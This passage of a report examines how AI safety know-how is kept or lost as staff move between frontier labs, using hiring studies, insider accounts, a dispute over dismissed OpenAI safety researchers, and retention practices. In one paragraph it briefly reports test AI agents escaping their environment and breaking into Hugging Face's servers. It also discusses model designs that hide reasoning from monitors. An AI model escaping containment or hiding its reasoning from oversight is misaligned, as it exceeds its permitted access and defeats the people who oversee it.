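Zeki found that 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. At least 60% took what they knew to another large AI developer, which supports the earlier argument that the field often keeps knowledge that one lab loses.

Economists and management researchers call the benefit to the new employer "learning by hiring". The evidence for it in ordinary information technology is fairly strong. Tambe and Hitt (2014) estimated that firms hiring experienced IT workers from IT-intensive employers gained the equivalent of 20% to 30% of the return those employers made on their own IT investment. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, cite this result and ask whether AI knowledge spreads the same way.

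Their study uses 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023, collected by the data company Revelio Labs:

1. They identified AI workers and mapped their moves between more than 16,000 American companies.
2. For each company, they measured the AI investments of the firms it had hired AI workers from.
3. They tested whether this helped to explain the company's output after allowing for its own inputs, using a standard economic formula called a Cobb-Douglas production function.

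Companies gained from the AI investments of the firms they hired from. After adjusting for the number of workers involved, the gain was two to three times as large as the gain from traditional IT investments.

But the benefit depended on where the new staff had worked. Firms that hired from companies with few layers of management and a habit of rapid experimentation had significant productivity gains, while those that hired from other companies gained little. Wang and colleagues suggest that people in flat, experimental firms become generalists who understand how a model fits into the rest of the business. Traditional IT knowledge spread mainly from large firms with standard, documented procedures, which staff could copy when they moved.

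Productive companies may find it easier to recruit from good employers. To account for this, Wang and colleagues looked for changes in hiring that had little to do with a company's own performance, such as those caused by differences in how strictly states enforce non-compete agreements, which stop people from joining a rival. Their results held up, so the study is better evidence of cause and effect than a simple comparison would be. However, it mostly concerns companies that use AI, not labs that build frontier models.

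Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, also used Revelio's records, for publicly traded companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia between 2010 and 2022. They identified AI jobs by searching titles and descriptions for 213 terms. They then scored each company by PageRank, which gives more weight to hires from companies that themselves have high scores.

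AI hiring became more concentrated. The top tenth of companies received 55.8% of the people moving out of AI jobs in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. But in the United States, only about 73% of the most central companies in the AI network kept that status from one year to the next, compared with about 91% in the network for other jobs.

A company whose PageRank score was one standard deviation higher had a market-based value about 2.3% higher the following year, even after Li and colleagues accounted for the size of its AI workforce. The link with earnings was weaker and could have been due to chance. In a separate comparison, companies that rose sharply in the network were later worth about 10% more than similar companies that did not.

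This is weak evidence that knowledge moved. Li and colleagues point out that improving prospects could attract both investors and AI workers, and that they did not measure knowledge transfer directly. Their sample also leaves out most movement between frontier labs, because OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies throughout the period and the study counts DeepMind as part of its parent company, Alphabet.

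### Whether safety practice moves too

Wang and colleagues measured productivity, so their result can't be assumed to hold for safety. Suppose the engineer in the invented case of the deleted check persuades her new employer to add the same check to its training runs, and each run then takes forty minutes longer. The new lab is safer, but a study of its output would show no benefit or a small loss.

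The same difference affects what a new employer wants to learn. An engineer who knows how to train a model more cheaply can demonstrate the method within weeks, so managers have good reason to listen. A safety lesson may concern a fault that the new lab has never noticed. The newcomer then has to convince colleagues that it could happen there, and team experiments suggest that established members often ignore what a newcomer could contribute.

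People may also move into a different kind of work. Lilian Weng, who once led safety work at OpenAI, left to co-found Thinking Machines. In July 2026, Axios noted reports that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. She knows a good deal about OpenAI's past safety work, and that knowledge could be valuable in the new job. But she would not be on the safety team, so its staff would need to ask her for it.

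Movement between labs is also lopsided. SignalFire's 2025 report found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one. SignalFire does not say whether it adjusted for company size. OpenAI had about 2.6 times as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2023, so if the eight-to-one ratio is a raw count, the difference per employee was closer to three to one. Either way, Anthropic had more opportunity to learn from OpenAI's mistakes than the reverse. Leike, for example, went to Anthropic after leading OpenAI's Superalignment team. If safety know-how moves with people, it collects at the labs where safety staff want to work, which may not be the labs that most need it.

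Legal restrictions slow the movement further. Nolan reported in 2025 that DeepMind was enforcing non-compete agreements of six to twelve months on some researchers, who received their normal salaries while they waited. By the time they can start a new job, some of their detailed knowledge of particular models will be out of date. A new employer may also be wary of asking them about their previous lab's work. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates.

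No study has followed a safety practice from one lab to another through the people who moved. The errors with graders that could read a model's reasoning offer a small clue. OpenAI had a policy of avoiding such grading, and far more engineers were moving from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way. Yet Anthropic had apparently not settled whether to avoid it when it trained Claude Opus 4. It isn't public when OpenAI adopted the policy or whether any of the people who moved knew about it, so the policy may have failed to spread only because those people didn't know about it.

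## Insider accounts: how sharing norms differ between labs

Labs differ in what they expect staff to write down, whom staff may tell and what people may say after they leave. Most public accounts of these norms come from former employees, who usually know one or two labs and often only one department. Many also have a grievance, a new employer or a cause to promote. Former employees are most reliable on mundane details, such as which tools a team used, because they have little reason to distort those.

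### Where staff record their work and who can read it

The most detailed description of OpenAI is Calvin French-Owen's *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025). French-Owen, an engineer, spent about a year at the company and helped launch Codex, its coding agent. He left without a dispute and wrote that he might go back, so he had some reason to describe the company favorably.

Everything at OpenAI ran on the chat service Slack, and one former employee received about ten emails in his whole time there. Chat can record the full argument behind a decision, but someone who joins later has to guess which channel to search and which words to use. OpenAI also had several Slack workspaces with different permissions, so some staff could not have found certain discussions.

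The code was in one very large shared repository, where French-Owen saw about half a dozen libraries for jobs such as managing queues or running AI agents. The team doing a piece of work usually decided how to do it. This let people start quickly, but it is awkward for safety because an engineer who fixes a fault in one of six similar libraries has to know about the other five to check them for the same fault.

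He also writes that researchers tended to work on whatever interested them, and that they would probably leave a problem alone if people considered it boring or solved. In the invented case of the deleted check, the script had passed every time for a year, so it would have seemed both boring and solved.

OpenAI grew from just over 1,000 employees to more than 3,000 while French-Owen was there, which put him in the top 30% by tenure after a year. This agrees well with the staff records. If 18% of staff leave in a year while headcount triples, about 27% (0.82/3) of the staff at the end will have been there for more than a year.

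According to second-hand reports, researchers at Anthropic keep running notebooks that colleagues can read. These could preserve failed attempts and early doubts, which rarely reach a finished document. It isn't clear how many people keep one, or whether a newcomer can read the notebook of someone who has left. Even less is public about where DeepMind's staff record their work and who can read it.

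### What labs publish

Published research is harder to lose than an internal document, and its authors can still discuss it openly after they change jobs.

French-Owen found that many people at OpenAI worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and help with biological weapons. He wrote that most of this work was unpublished and that the company should release more of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who left in 2024, was much more critical of OpenAI. He told Fortune about a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Despite their different opinions of the company, both thought it was holding back safety research. Neither could say how much of that research would have been useful to other labs.

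In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. According to current and former researchers, the company had also tightened its review of papers, and authors often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Some said the company was especially reluctant to release papers that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors'. A person close to the company told the newspaper that DeepMind did not block papers about security flaws.

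Colleagues inside DeepMind may still be able to read a draft during an embargo, so the embargo mainly delays what other labs can learn. Some authors will also leave before publication, and they may then be unable to discuss the work. If 12% of staff leave each year, a paper with ten authors has a 47% chance of losing at least one within six months (1 − 0.88^5).

Anthropic's rules on publishing are not public, but some of its rules on talking to outsiders are, so a new employee can at least look those up. In 2026, the company decided to give staff from METR, a non-profit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI, access similar to an employee's. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says Anthropic's rule is that its own staff should share information with METR except in categories it considers likely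 to leak, such as model architectures (the internal designs of models).

### What people may say after they leave

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Vox revealed that people who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their wealth. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that month that Kokotajlo, a former employee, said he had given up his equity so he could criticise the company.

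After the terms became public, OpenAI removed them from its standard paperwork and released former employees from the promise unless it had been mutual. The company said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Anthropic had used similar promises in some severance agreements but had not tied them to vested equity. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was removing them and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

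These changes gave former staff more freedom to criticise, but they must still keep confidential information secret. That duty matters more for retaining know-how. A former engineer may now say that a lab was careless, but probably can't describe how a particular safeguard failed, which is the information another engineer could use.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where staff record work | Slack and a shared code repository (2025) | Notebooks, by second-hand report | Little public information |
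| Who inside may see it | Depends on the Slack workspace (2025) | Notebooks reportedly open to colleagues | Little public information |
| What staff may publish or share | Most safety work unpublished, according to French-Owen (2025) | Staff may brief METR, with exceptions such as model architectures (2026) | Six-month embargo on some papers (2025) |
| What a leaver may say | Most may criticise (since 2024) but must keep secrets | May raise safety concerns (since 2024) but must keep secrets | No public account of rules on criticism |

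The dates matter because the labs have grown so much since some of these accounts were written. A norm that French-Owen saw at OpenAI in 2025 may be unfamiliar to most people who work there now.

### When people bring other habits

People who change employers bring their habits with them. French-Owen noticed that many of OpenAI's engineers had come from Meta and that core parts of its infrastructure resembled Meta's. Engineers had built their own version of TAO, a Meta data system. OpenAI did not enforce a common style, and he also found code by Google veterans, designed for very large scale, alongside throwaway notebooks by recent PhD graduates.

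Engineers' habits about whom to tell are harder to notice than their habits about code. Suppose an engineer moves from a lab where colleagues read each other's notebooks to one with restricted workspaces. He reports a faulty grader in his team's channel and assumes that anyone affected will see it, but most of them don't have access. An engineer who moves in the other direction may tell only her manager, although she could have told everyone. Both engineers reported the fault, but the people who inherit the code may never hear of it. No study has measured how often this happens at AI labs.

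Confidentiality agreements may also prevent newcomers from giving the evidence for what they say. "Graders can sometimes see the reasoning" is a useful warning, but colleagues will take it more seriously if the newcomer can describe the run that went wrong.

Asking a former colleague for help is legally risky too. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, and MacRumors' *Apple Sues OpenAI for Stealing Trade Secrets to Build AI Hardware* (2026) summarises the complaint. Apple alleges that an engineer who had joined OpenAI kept his Apple laptop and exploited a security flaw to download dozens of confidential documents. It also alleges that an Apple employee he had stayed in touch with continued to update him about projects and suppliers.

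OpenAI denies the allegations and argues that Apple wants to stop its staff from leaving for a competitor. At a hearing on 14 October, the judge said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple and issue an injunction. OpenAI then agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. The agreement did not settle whether any secrets were stolen.

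The case concerns consumer devices, and downloading confidential files is very different from asking a former colleague what a script is for. But the engineer in the invented example now works for a rival. If her successor asks her about the check, he reveals that his lab still uses it. He may reveal much more if he explains why he is asking.

Trade secret law also gives companies a reason to discourage even harmless conversations. To win a trade secret case in the United States, a company must show that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret, as Anadolu Agency's *Could Apple’s lawsuit become OpenAI’s biggest legal threat?* explains. A lab that lets staff talk freely with former colleagues about its training methods could find it harder to show that it took those steps.

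### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute that followed was partly about what staff could tell outsiders.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the incident. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

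In September, a press article described Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to trace the source. Hindustan Times reported that the company suspected three safety researchers of giving details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages on the Signal app to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

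OpenAI's research leaders defended the firing of three safety researchers, saying an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (statement printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). They said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, and that the company forgives good-faith mistakes. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said OpenAI was still committed to bringing in outside assessors.

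The researchers gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They denied being the source of the press article, and each of them described a different situation:

- Korbak said the company was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while he was working on it, and that he had tried to follow them as they stood. He also said on X that managers told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, gave no details and put nothing in writing.
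- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He said he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to end her access, which it failed to do, and that when she opened a sensitive email by accident she told the executive within minutes.

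Both sides could be partly right about the rules. A company can have a clear written policy while its staff, with their managers' knowledge, share more than the policy allows. French-Owen had described small groups at OpenAI starting projects without asking permission, so such a gap is plausible. But OpenAI has not published the policies or its evidence, and some of the messages may no longer exist, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers broke a rule they knew about.

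Each side also had something to protect, since OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and the researchers were defending their reputations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record. He also accepts that legal and ethical reasons could prevent the company from explaining itself. In 2024, OpenAI had fired another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

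The three researchers feared a chilling effect. They argued that if behaviour that was normal last month can now lead to sudden dismissal, everyone at the company has to guess what is allowed. They asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Their fear is reasonable, since surveys in other workplaces link psychological safety with less knowledge hiding. But nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's remaining safety staff, so the size of the effect is unknown. thezvi argues that OpenAI would struggle to reverse the effect with an announcement, because it would say that it welcomed open debate whether or not this was true. Staff are more likely to believe that OpenAI welcomes debate if they see outspoken colleagues keep their jobs and win promotion.

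OpenAI also lost what the three knew. Korbak had been working on why the reasoning of its newest models had become harder to monitor, and Wang had co-led its safety cases programme. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak says a guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. Such an exit leaves no time for a handover. Former colleagues with a question would have to contact someone the company had accused of mishandling information. If the accusations were true, OpenAI may have had to accept this loss.

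### The security case for restricting access

AI labs have good reason to fear theft. The Free Press Journal reports that, a few weeks before the dismissals, police had arrested a man for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. OpenAI has also accused a former employee who returned to Apple of sending more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts. Apple said its policies forbid using a former employer's confidential information. Stolen model designs could help a less careful developer catch up. Even a document purely about safety can be dangerous, because an explanation of how a safeguard failed may help someone defeat it.

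The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance, an invented figure, of leaking a document in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 5% if 50 people can read the document and about 95% if 3,000 can.

Very tight restrictions create the opposite risk, that knowledge is lost when people leave. At the rate in OpenAI's older retention figures, a third of recent hires leave within two years. If only two people understand a safeguard and they leave independently, there is an 11% chance that both will be gone by then. With ten people, the chance is far below 1%. A lab could therefore keep most secrets within a group of a few dozen with little danger of losing them. It is harder to make sure that the group includes whoever later takes over the code.

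Labs can often share a safety lesson without revealing confidential details. An engineer can tell colleagues that a grader saw the model's reasoning without describing the model's architecture. Anthropic's rule for METR depends on doing this, but the dispute over Astra shows that it isn't always possible. If the concern is that a new design hides the model's reasoning, a researcher can't explain the concern properly without saying something about the design. A lab that bans all discussion of designs with outsiders therefore also prevents them from checking one of the more serious risks.

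### Reasons for leaving and the case for staying

Safety staff have often said they left because they no longer trusted their employer's priorities. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he said safety had come second to products and his team was short of computing power. According to Digital Market Reports, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

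Mrinank Sharma gave broader reasons for leaving Anthropic in February 2026. His two-page letter warned that "the world is in peril", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). He wrote about several connected crises, including AI, and planned to write and study poetry.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, having moved there from OpenAI earlier in the year. He had trained models rather than worked on safety. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that people at Anthropic understood the danger but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) says that he was leaving the AI industry, so no other lab stood to gain his knowledge.

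These explanations come from people who chose to publish them, and people who leave for more money or shorter hours seldom publish their reasons. French-Owen guessed that about 70% of departures among OpenAI's leaders were due solely to how drastically their jobs had changed in two or three years.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers whose work made modern AI possible, wrote the best-known call for safety staff to leave, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He argues that safety work inside the companies is not doing enough to slow a dangerous race, and rejects each company's claim that it must be first because its rivals would be less responsible. He has an interest in persuading staff to leave, since he runs LawZero, a non-profit developing safer AI that wants to recruit them. In November, he told CBS News that lab researchers who care about humanity should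 reconsider what they are doing.

Bengio accepts real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Evan Hubinger remains at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, although he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He says the company is trying its best but has no plan for aligning superintelligence.

Their know-how gives experienced safety staff another reason to stay at a lab. If they leave, the lab will probably keep training models with people who know less, and much of what the departing staff know about that lab would be of little use at LawZero.

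This argument assumes that the lab would train and release much the same models without its safety staff. But if a lab needs a credible safety team to satisfy its customers, regulators or other employees, the people who stay may be helping it move faster. Nobody has good evidence on how a lab would behave if most of its safety staff resigned.

Staying also achieves little if people stop objecting. Coxon described an atmosphere of near-resignation at Anthropic, with staff concentrating on making their own work as safe as possible even if they thought the whole project might spiral out of control. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had not given up. They had helped outsiders investigate the Hugging Face incident, which they could hardly have done after quitting, but they lost their jobs within weeks of METR's report.

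## Practices for keeping know-how inside a lab

A lab can use pay to retain the people who know why its safeguards exist, or it can make sure that colleagues, documents or software keep that knowledge after they leave. Pay gets most of the public attention, but it doesn't preserve the knowledge of people who leave anyway.

### Keeping people

Frontier labs pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning employees come to own them in stages and lose the rest if they leave. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, reports that OpenAI's stock pay equaled nearly half of its annual revenue. The average per worker was about six times the equivalent figure at Google when it went public, after adjusting for inflation. OpenAI has also paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

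At the same time, OpenAI has dropped a term that discouraged early departures. Technology companies usually make new employees wait 12 months before any shares vest. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would end the wait entirely. The reported aim was to let newcomers take risks without fear of losing their jobs before they received any shares. This might help safety a little, because a newcomer with less to lose can more easily report a problem. It also reduces what employees lose by leaving after a few months.

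It is hard to tell how well such pay works. The staff records suggest that about 21% of OpenAI's researchers and engineers left in 2025 despite it, but more might have left without it. Vesting is also much less effective when a rival compensates recruits for the shares they give up by leaving, as Meta did in its 2025 offers.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers. He said on a podcast that it would be unfair to pay one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague, and that several employees had turned Meta down. At least two engineers reportedly left for Meta, according to TechRepublic.

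After Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, its staff had a financial reason to stay but could also afford to leave. An employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would have, on average, about $66 million of stock once it vests, according to a New York Times analysis (Weinberg, *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*). If the award vests evenly over four years, an employee who leaves after two would give up $33 million but keep the other $33 million, which is enough never to work again.

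The largest gains went to people who had joined by the end of 2024, when Anthropic had 940 employees. They are also the most likely to remember why its older safeguards exist. A lab can protect itself against scattered departures by having several people understand each safeguard, but this works less well if all of them can afford to retire in the same year.

Anthropic's rules on selling shares will probably not keep many staff from leaving. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* says that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, they must use trading plans that fix each sale in advance. The same schedule applies to former employees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, so people who resign don't have to wait longer to sell the shares they already own. The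 Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that a share buyback in 2025 was open to current and former staff with at least two years' service, so it gave people who had already served that long no reason to stay longer.

The effect of the listing on departures is still unknown. Palazzolo asked about it in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day trading began. Andrew Benson of Hill.com, which tracks private-company shares, said that very few people had been leaving and that staff understood what they could give up by going, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. At the time he was describing, most staff could not yet sell their shares. Departures in the months after the first quarterly results will be more informative.

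Money seems to do little to keep people who leave over principle. Daniel Kokotajlo said he had given up his OpenAI equity so that he could criticise the company. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic about three weeks before its prospectus was due, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). He had joined only that year, though, and may have had few vested shares. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in 2024 after more than six years. He said one reason was the limits on publishing, which a bonus would not have removed.

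These cases can't show how often money persuades people to stay, because those who stay don't publish resignation letters. Money may also keep people quiet. An employee with $33 million still to vest has a strong reason not to annoy the company, so the lab might keep someone who knows about a fault but never hear about it.

Amodei has reportedly worried that large sums of money could make it harder to keep staff who are committed to the mission. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* reports that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. The question may put off some people who care only about money, but a well-prepared candidate can guess the answer Anthropic wants.

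Non-compete agreements discourage researchers from leaving for a rival. California law makes almost all of them void, so OpenAI and Anthropic can't rely on them for staff there. DeepMind has used them in Britain, paying researchers until the restriction ends. These agreements protect secrets better than they preserve know-how, because the researcher still stops working for the lab. A lab could preserve more know-how by asking the researcher to spend some of the paid months answering questions from whoever took over the work.

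### Spreading knowledge among people

In the invented case of the deleted check, the successor needed to find a colleague who had seen the check catch a problem. With paired work, two engineers maintain the check together and discuss any odd results, so when one of them leaves, the other already has that experience. Each also picks up judgement that the other could not have written down.

Studies outside AI support this fairly well, finding that teams performed better when their members had trained or worked together. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Academia x Industry*, describe the same process in chip design, where much of the knowledge is unwritten, such as the reasons for exceptions to timing rules. By the time an expert left, colleagues had usually absorbed fragments of this knowledge through code review, mentoring and debugging. The paper draws on the experience of academics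 and of engineers at Meta, and does not measure how much of the knowledge was kept.

Pairing protects a lab only if the lab replaces whoever leaves. Suppose two people understand a safeguard and each has an 18% chance of leaving in any year, the rate implied by OpenAI's older retention figures. If the lab trains no replacements, there is a 40% chance that both will have left after five years. If it trains a new partner within three months of each departure, the chance that it loses both at once during those five years is below 10%. Pairing does require two people to spend time on work that one could do, and managers under pressure to release a model may see this as waste.

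In an overlapping handover, a shorter version of paired work, the successor starts before the expert leaves. It depends on how much notice the expert gives, and two weeks is too short to pass on judgement about rare faults. The best use of the time is for the successor to do the job from the written instructions while the expert watches. For *CHOIR*, a study of university research labs, Lee, Abbas and colleagues (2026) interviewed a student who could not get a procedure to work because the notes left out a step, and the people who wrote them had already graduated. A trial run before they left would have exposed the missing step.

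Exit interviews take less time but probably capture much less know-how. A personnel manager can ask why someone is leaving but won't know which safeguards to ask about. That person's successor could ask better questions, such as which rule someone is likely to delete by mistake. Even then, the departing employee has to guess what other people don't know, and people who leave angry may not want to help.

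Rotation moves people through a role so that several of them learn it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a staff committee that oversees decisions such as which safeguards a model needs. In April 2025, the company said that the group's leadership rotated in one-year terms. According to the newsletter Obsolete, OpenAI wanted to balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with "fresh and timely perspectives". The chair at the time, Sandhini Agarwal, had been at OpenAI for five years.

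If OpenAI changed the chair every year and 18% of its staff left each year, after five years it would have between three and four current or former chairs on staff, compared with one if the chair were permanent. But each would have led the group for only a year, and in the invented lab, a chair would probably not see a grader exposed to the reasoning in that time. Rotation therefore suits knowledge that is needed often, such as how to run a release decision. For rare failures, a former chair should stay on as an adviser, or the group should have long-serving members.

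A one-year term would have been longer than some safety leads have recently served. OpenAI set up its Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks, in December 2023. It moved the team's head to other work in July 2024, and the next head stepped down about eight months later. OpenAI then spread the team's work across several other teams. A planned rotation is better because everyone knows when the handover will come. But it doesn't ensure that the rest of the company knows who is responsible for what. One former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that staff could not tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept those promises or who was working on them.

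### Putting knowledge into documents and tools

A decision record is a short note that states what a team decided and why. For the invented check, it could read: "Graders must not see the model's reasoning. One grader saw it for two months and nobody noticed. If the scores match too neatly, make sure the scrambling still works. Remove this check only when the training system can no longer pass reasoning to a grader." The engineer could have written this in five minutes. It would have given her successor the reason for the check, a sign that it had broken and a condition for removing it.

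Lee, Zhang and colleagues want chip companies to record constraints, assumptions and acceptance criteria in formats that both people and software can read. They argue that AI makes this more urgent. When engineers did all the work, a successor could rediscover some unwritten rules by talking to colleagues, but an AI agent designing a circuit can't follow those rules and may break them without anyone noticing.

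People often don't write such records, or let them go out of date. Of the 11 professors whom Lee, Abbas and colleagues interviewed, seven had written guidance for their labs, ranging from two pages to more than 80. Most of them said it was incomplete or outdated, and one noted that every addition meant more text to maintain. The neglect of NASA's lessons database suggests that ordering people to write things down is not enough. A record is more likely to stay up to date if it sits beside the code it explains, because anyone who changes the code will see it.

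A safety case makes it harder to leave the reason out, because the argument depends on it. In the invented lab, staff might argue in the case that they would notice misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. That claim depends on training never having rewarded reasoning for looking good, and the evidence for this is that the check passed before every run. Anyone who deletes the check would then visibly remove evidence the argument needs. OpenAI has had a programme for writing safety cases, but there is little evidence on how well they preserve knowledge. They could fail if staff copy the last model's case and change the name without checking whether the argument still applies.

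System cards are a weaker form of memory because labs write them for outsiders and leave out most of the internal history and anything secret. But they are public, so a new employee can read them without asking for permission. Labs sometimes publish them late or not at all, so someone who wants to know how a lab tested a model may not find a public record. Obsolete reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. OpenAI also released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the tool's safety report.

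Automatic checks are the most dependable way to keep a rule in force. A check that blocks a training run works at any hour, even if everyone on the team is new and nobody has read the manual. Software can also find errors that people have missed, as OpenAI's scan of its old training runs showed.

But a lab that relies on a check can gradually lose the knowledge behind it. Before the lab had the check, engineers had to remember that graders must not see the reasoning, and they discussed this when they set up a run. Afterwards they could stop thinking about it. The script contains the condition for passing but doesn't explain what happened in the run that went wrong. When engineers rebuild the training system, the check may keep passing because it no longer tests anything.

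A lab can reduce this risk by giving the reason for the check in its failure message and by requiring a named owner to approve any deletion. The lab could also plant harmless faults, which would help it measure forgetting, let new staff see the check catch something, and quickly show if the check had broken.

Engineers have traditionally kept design and testing separate, but Lee, Zhang and colleagues report many cases in which AI produced both a design and its tests. If an AI model misunderstands a rule, it can make the same mistake in the code and the tests, and the tests will then pass.

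### Using AI systems as organisational memory

AI systems could make records easier to write and find. The best evidence that they can also pass on unwritten skill comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 support workers who received an AI assistant trained on the conversations of successful colleagues. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports that productivity rose by 15% on average and that novices gained the most. Support workers handle similar problems all day, which gives a model many examples to learn from, but a lab may have only one or two examples of a particular safeguard failing.

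CHOIR is closer to what a safety team would need. It is a chatbot that Lee, Abbas and colleagues added to the Slack workspaces of four university research labs. It works as follows:

1. A member asks a question. The chatbot searches the lab's documents and answers with links to the passages it used. If the documents don't contain the answer, it is supposed to say so instead of guessing.
2. The member can share the question and answer with the whole lab or with selected people, anonymously if they prefer.
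3. When a useful answer comes up in conversation, anyone can ask the chatbot to turn it into a proposed addition to the documents.
4. The lab's director edits, approves or rejects the proposal.

Four directors and 18 students had access to the chatbot for a month in the summer of 2025. They asked 107 questions, and it could answer 45 of them (42%) from the documents. The other 62 were potentially just as useful, because each pointed to something the lab had not written down.

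Most directors never saw those gaps. In three of the labs, students mainly asked in private, often because they were afraid of looking ignorant. Students shared only 11 of the 95 questions they asked, six of them anonymously. Two directors wondered whether anyone was using the chatbot. Students also rarely proposed additions, partly because they worried that a mistake would stay in the documents and mislead people.

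In the remaining lab, by contrast, the students got on well and asked all 14 of their questions in public. The director then added 1,153 words to the documents, more than half of the total for all four labs, though he also had more to add because he started with almost nothing written down. He made every change without the chatbot's drafting tool, so the students' openness may have mattered more than the software.

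The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show that CHOIR worked better than a shared document. One of the labs belonged to a member of the research team, and the researchers had prepared initial documents for two others. Even so, the problem with private questions could easily arise in an AI lab. If the successor in the invented case had asked a chatbot about the check, the chatbot would have found nothing, and his colleagues would never have known he was thinking of deleting the check. One student in the trial suggested sending directors a weekly summary of questions without names. That would help, though in a team of five people it might be easy to guess who asked.

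Staff must also be willing to let AI systems use what they know. Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* with 61 professionals in sales, marketing, management and human resources. Each handled a simulated problem from their own field, such as an employee's private complaint about a manager, and explained their reasoning to simulated coworkers. A language model then turned their answers into an agent skill, a package of instructions that an AI agent can use for similar work. The researchers asked half the professionals whether AI systems could reuse the material, and the other half whether human professionals could.

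Of the people asked about AI, 77% agreed, compared with 97% of those asked about humans. Seven people refused in the AI group and one in the other, so the size of the gap is uncertain. People in the AI group expected to lose more of the influence their expertise gave them and more control over how others interpreted it. Five of the 30 mentioned a fear of being replaced, compared with one of the 31 in the other group. They said that credit, and the right to correct or withdraw their contribution, would make them more willing to share.

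Those who agreed were least willing to release their conversations, whether to an AI system or a person. This is a problem for a safety team, because colleagues often explain the reason for a decision in conversation and record only the result. AI lab staff may be more comfortable with AI than these professionals were, but they also know better how quickly it could take over their work.

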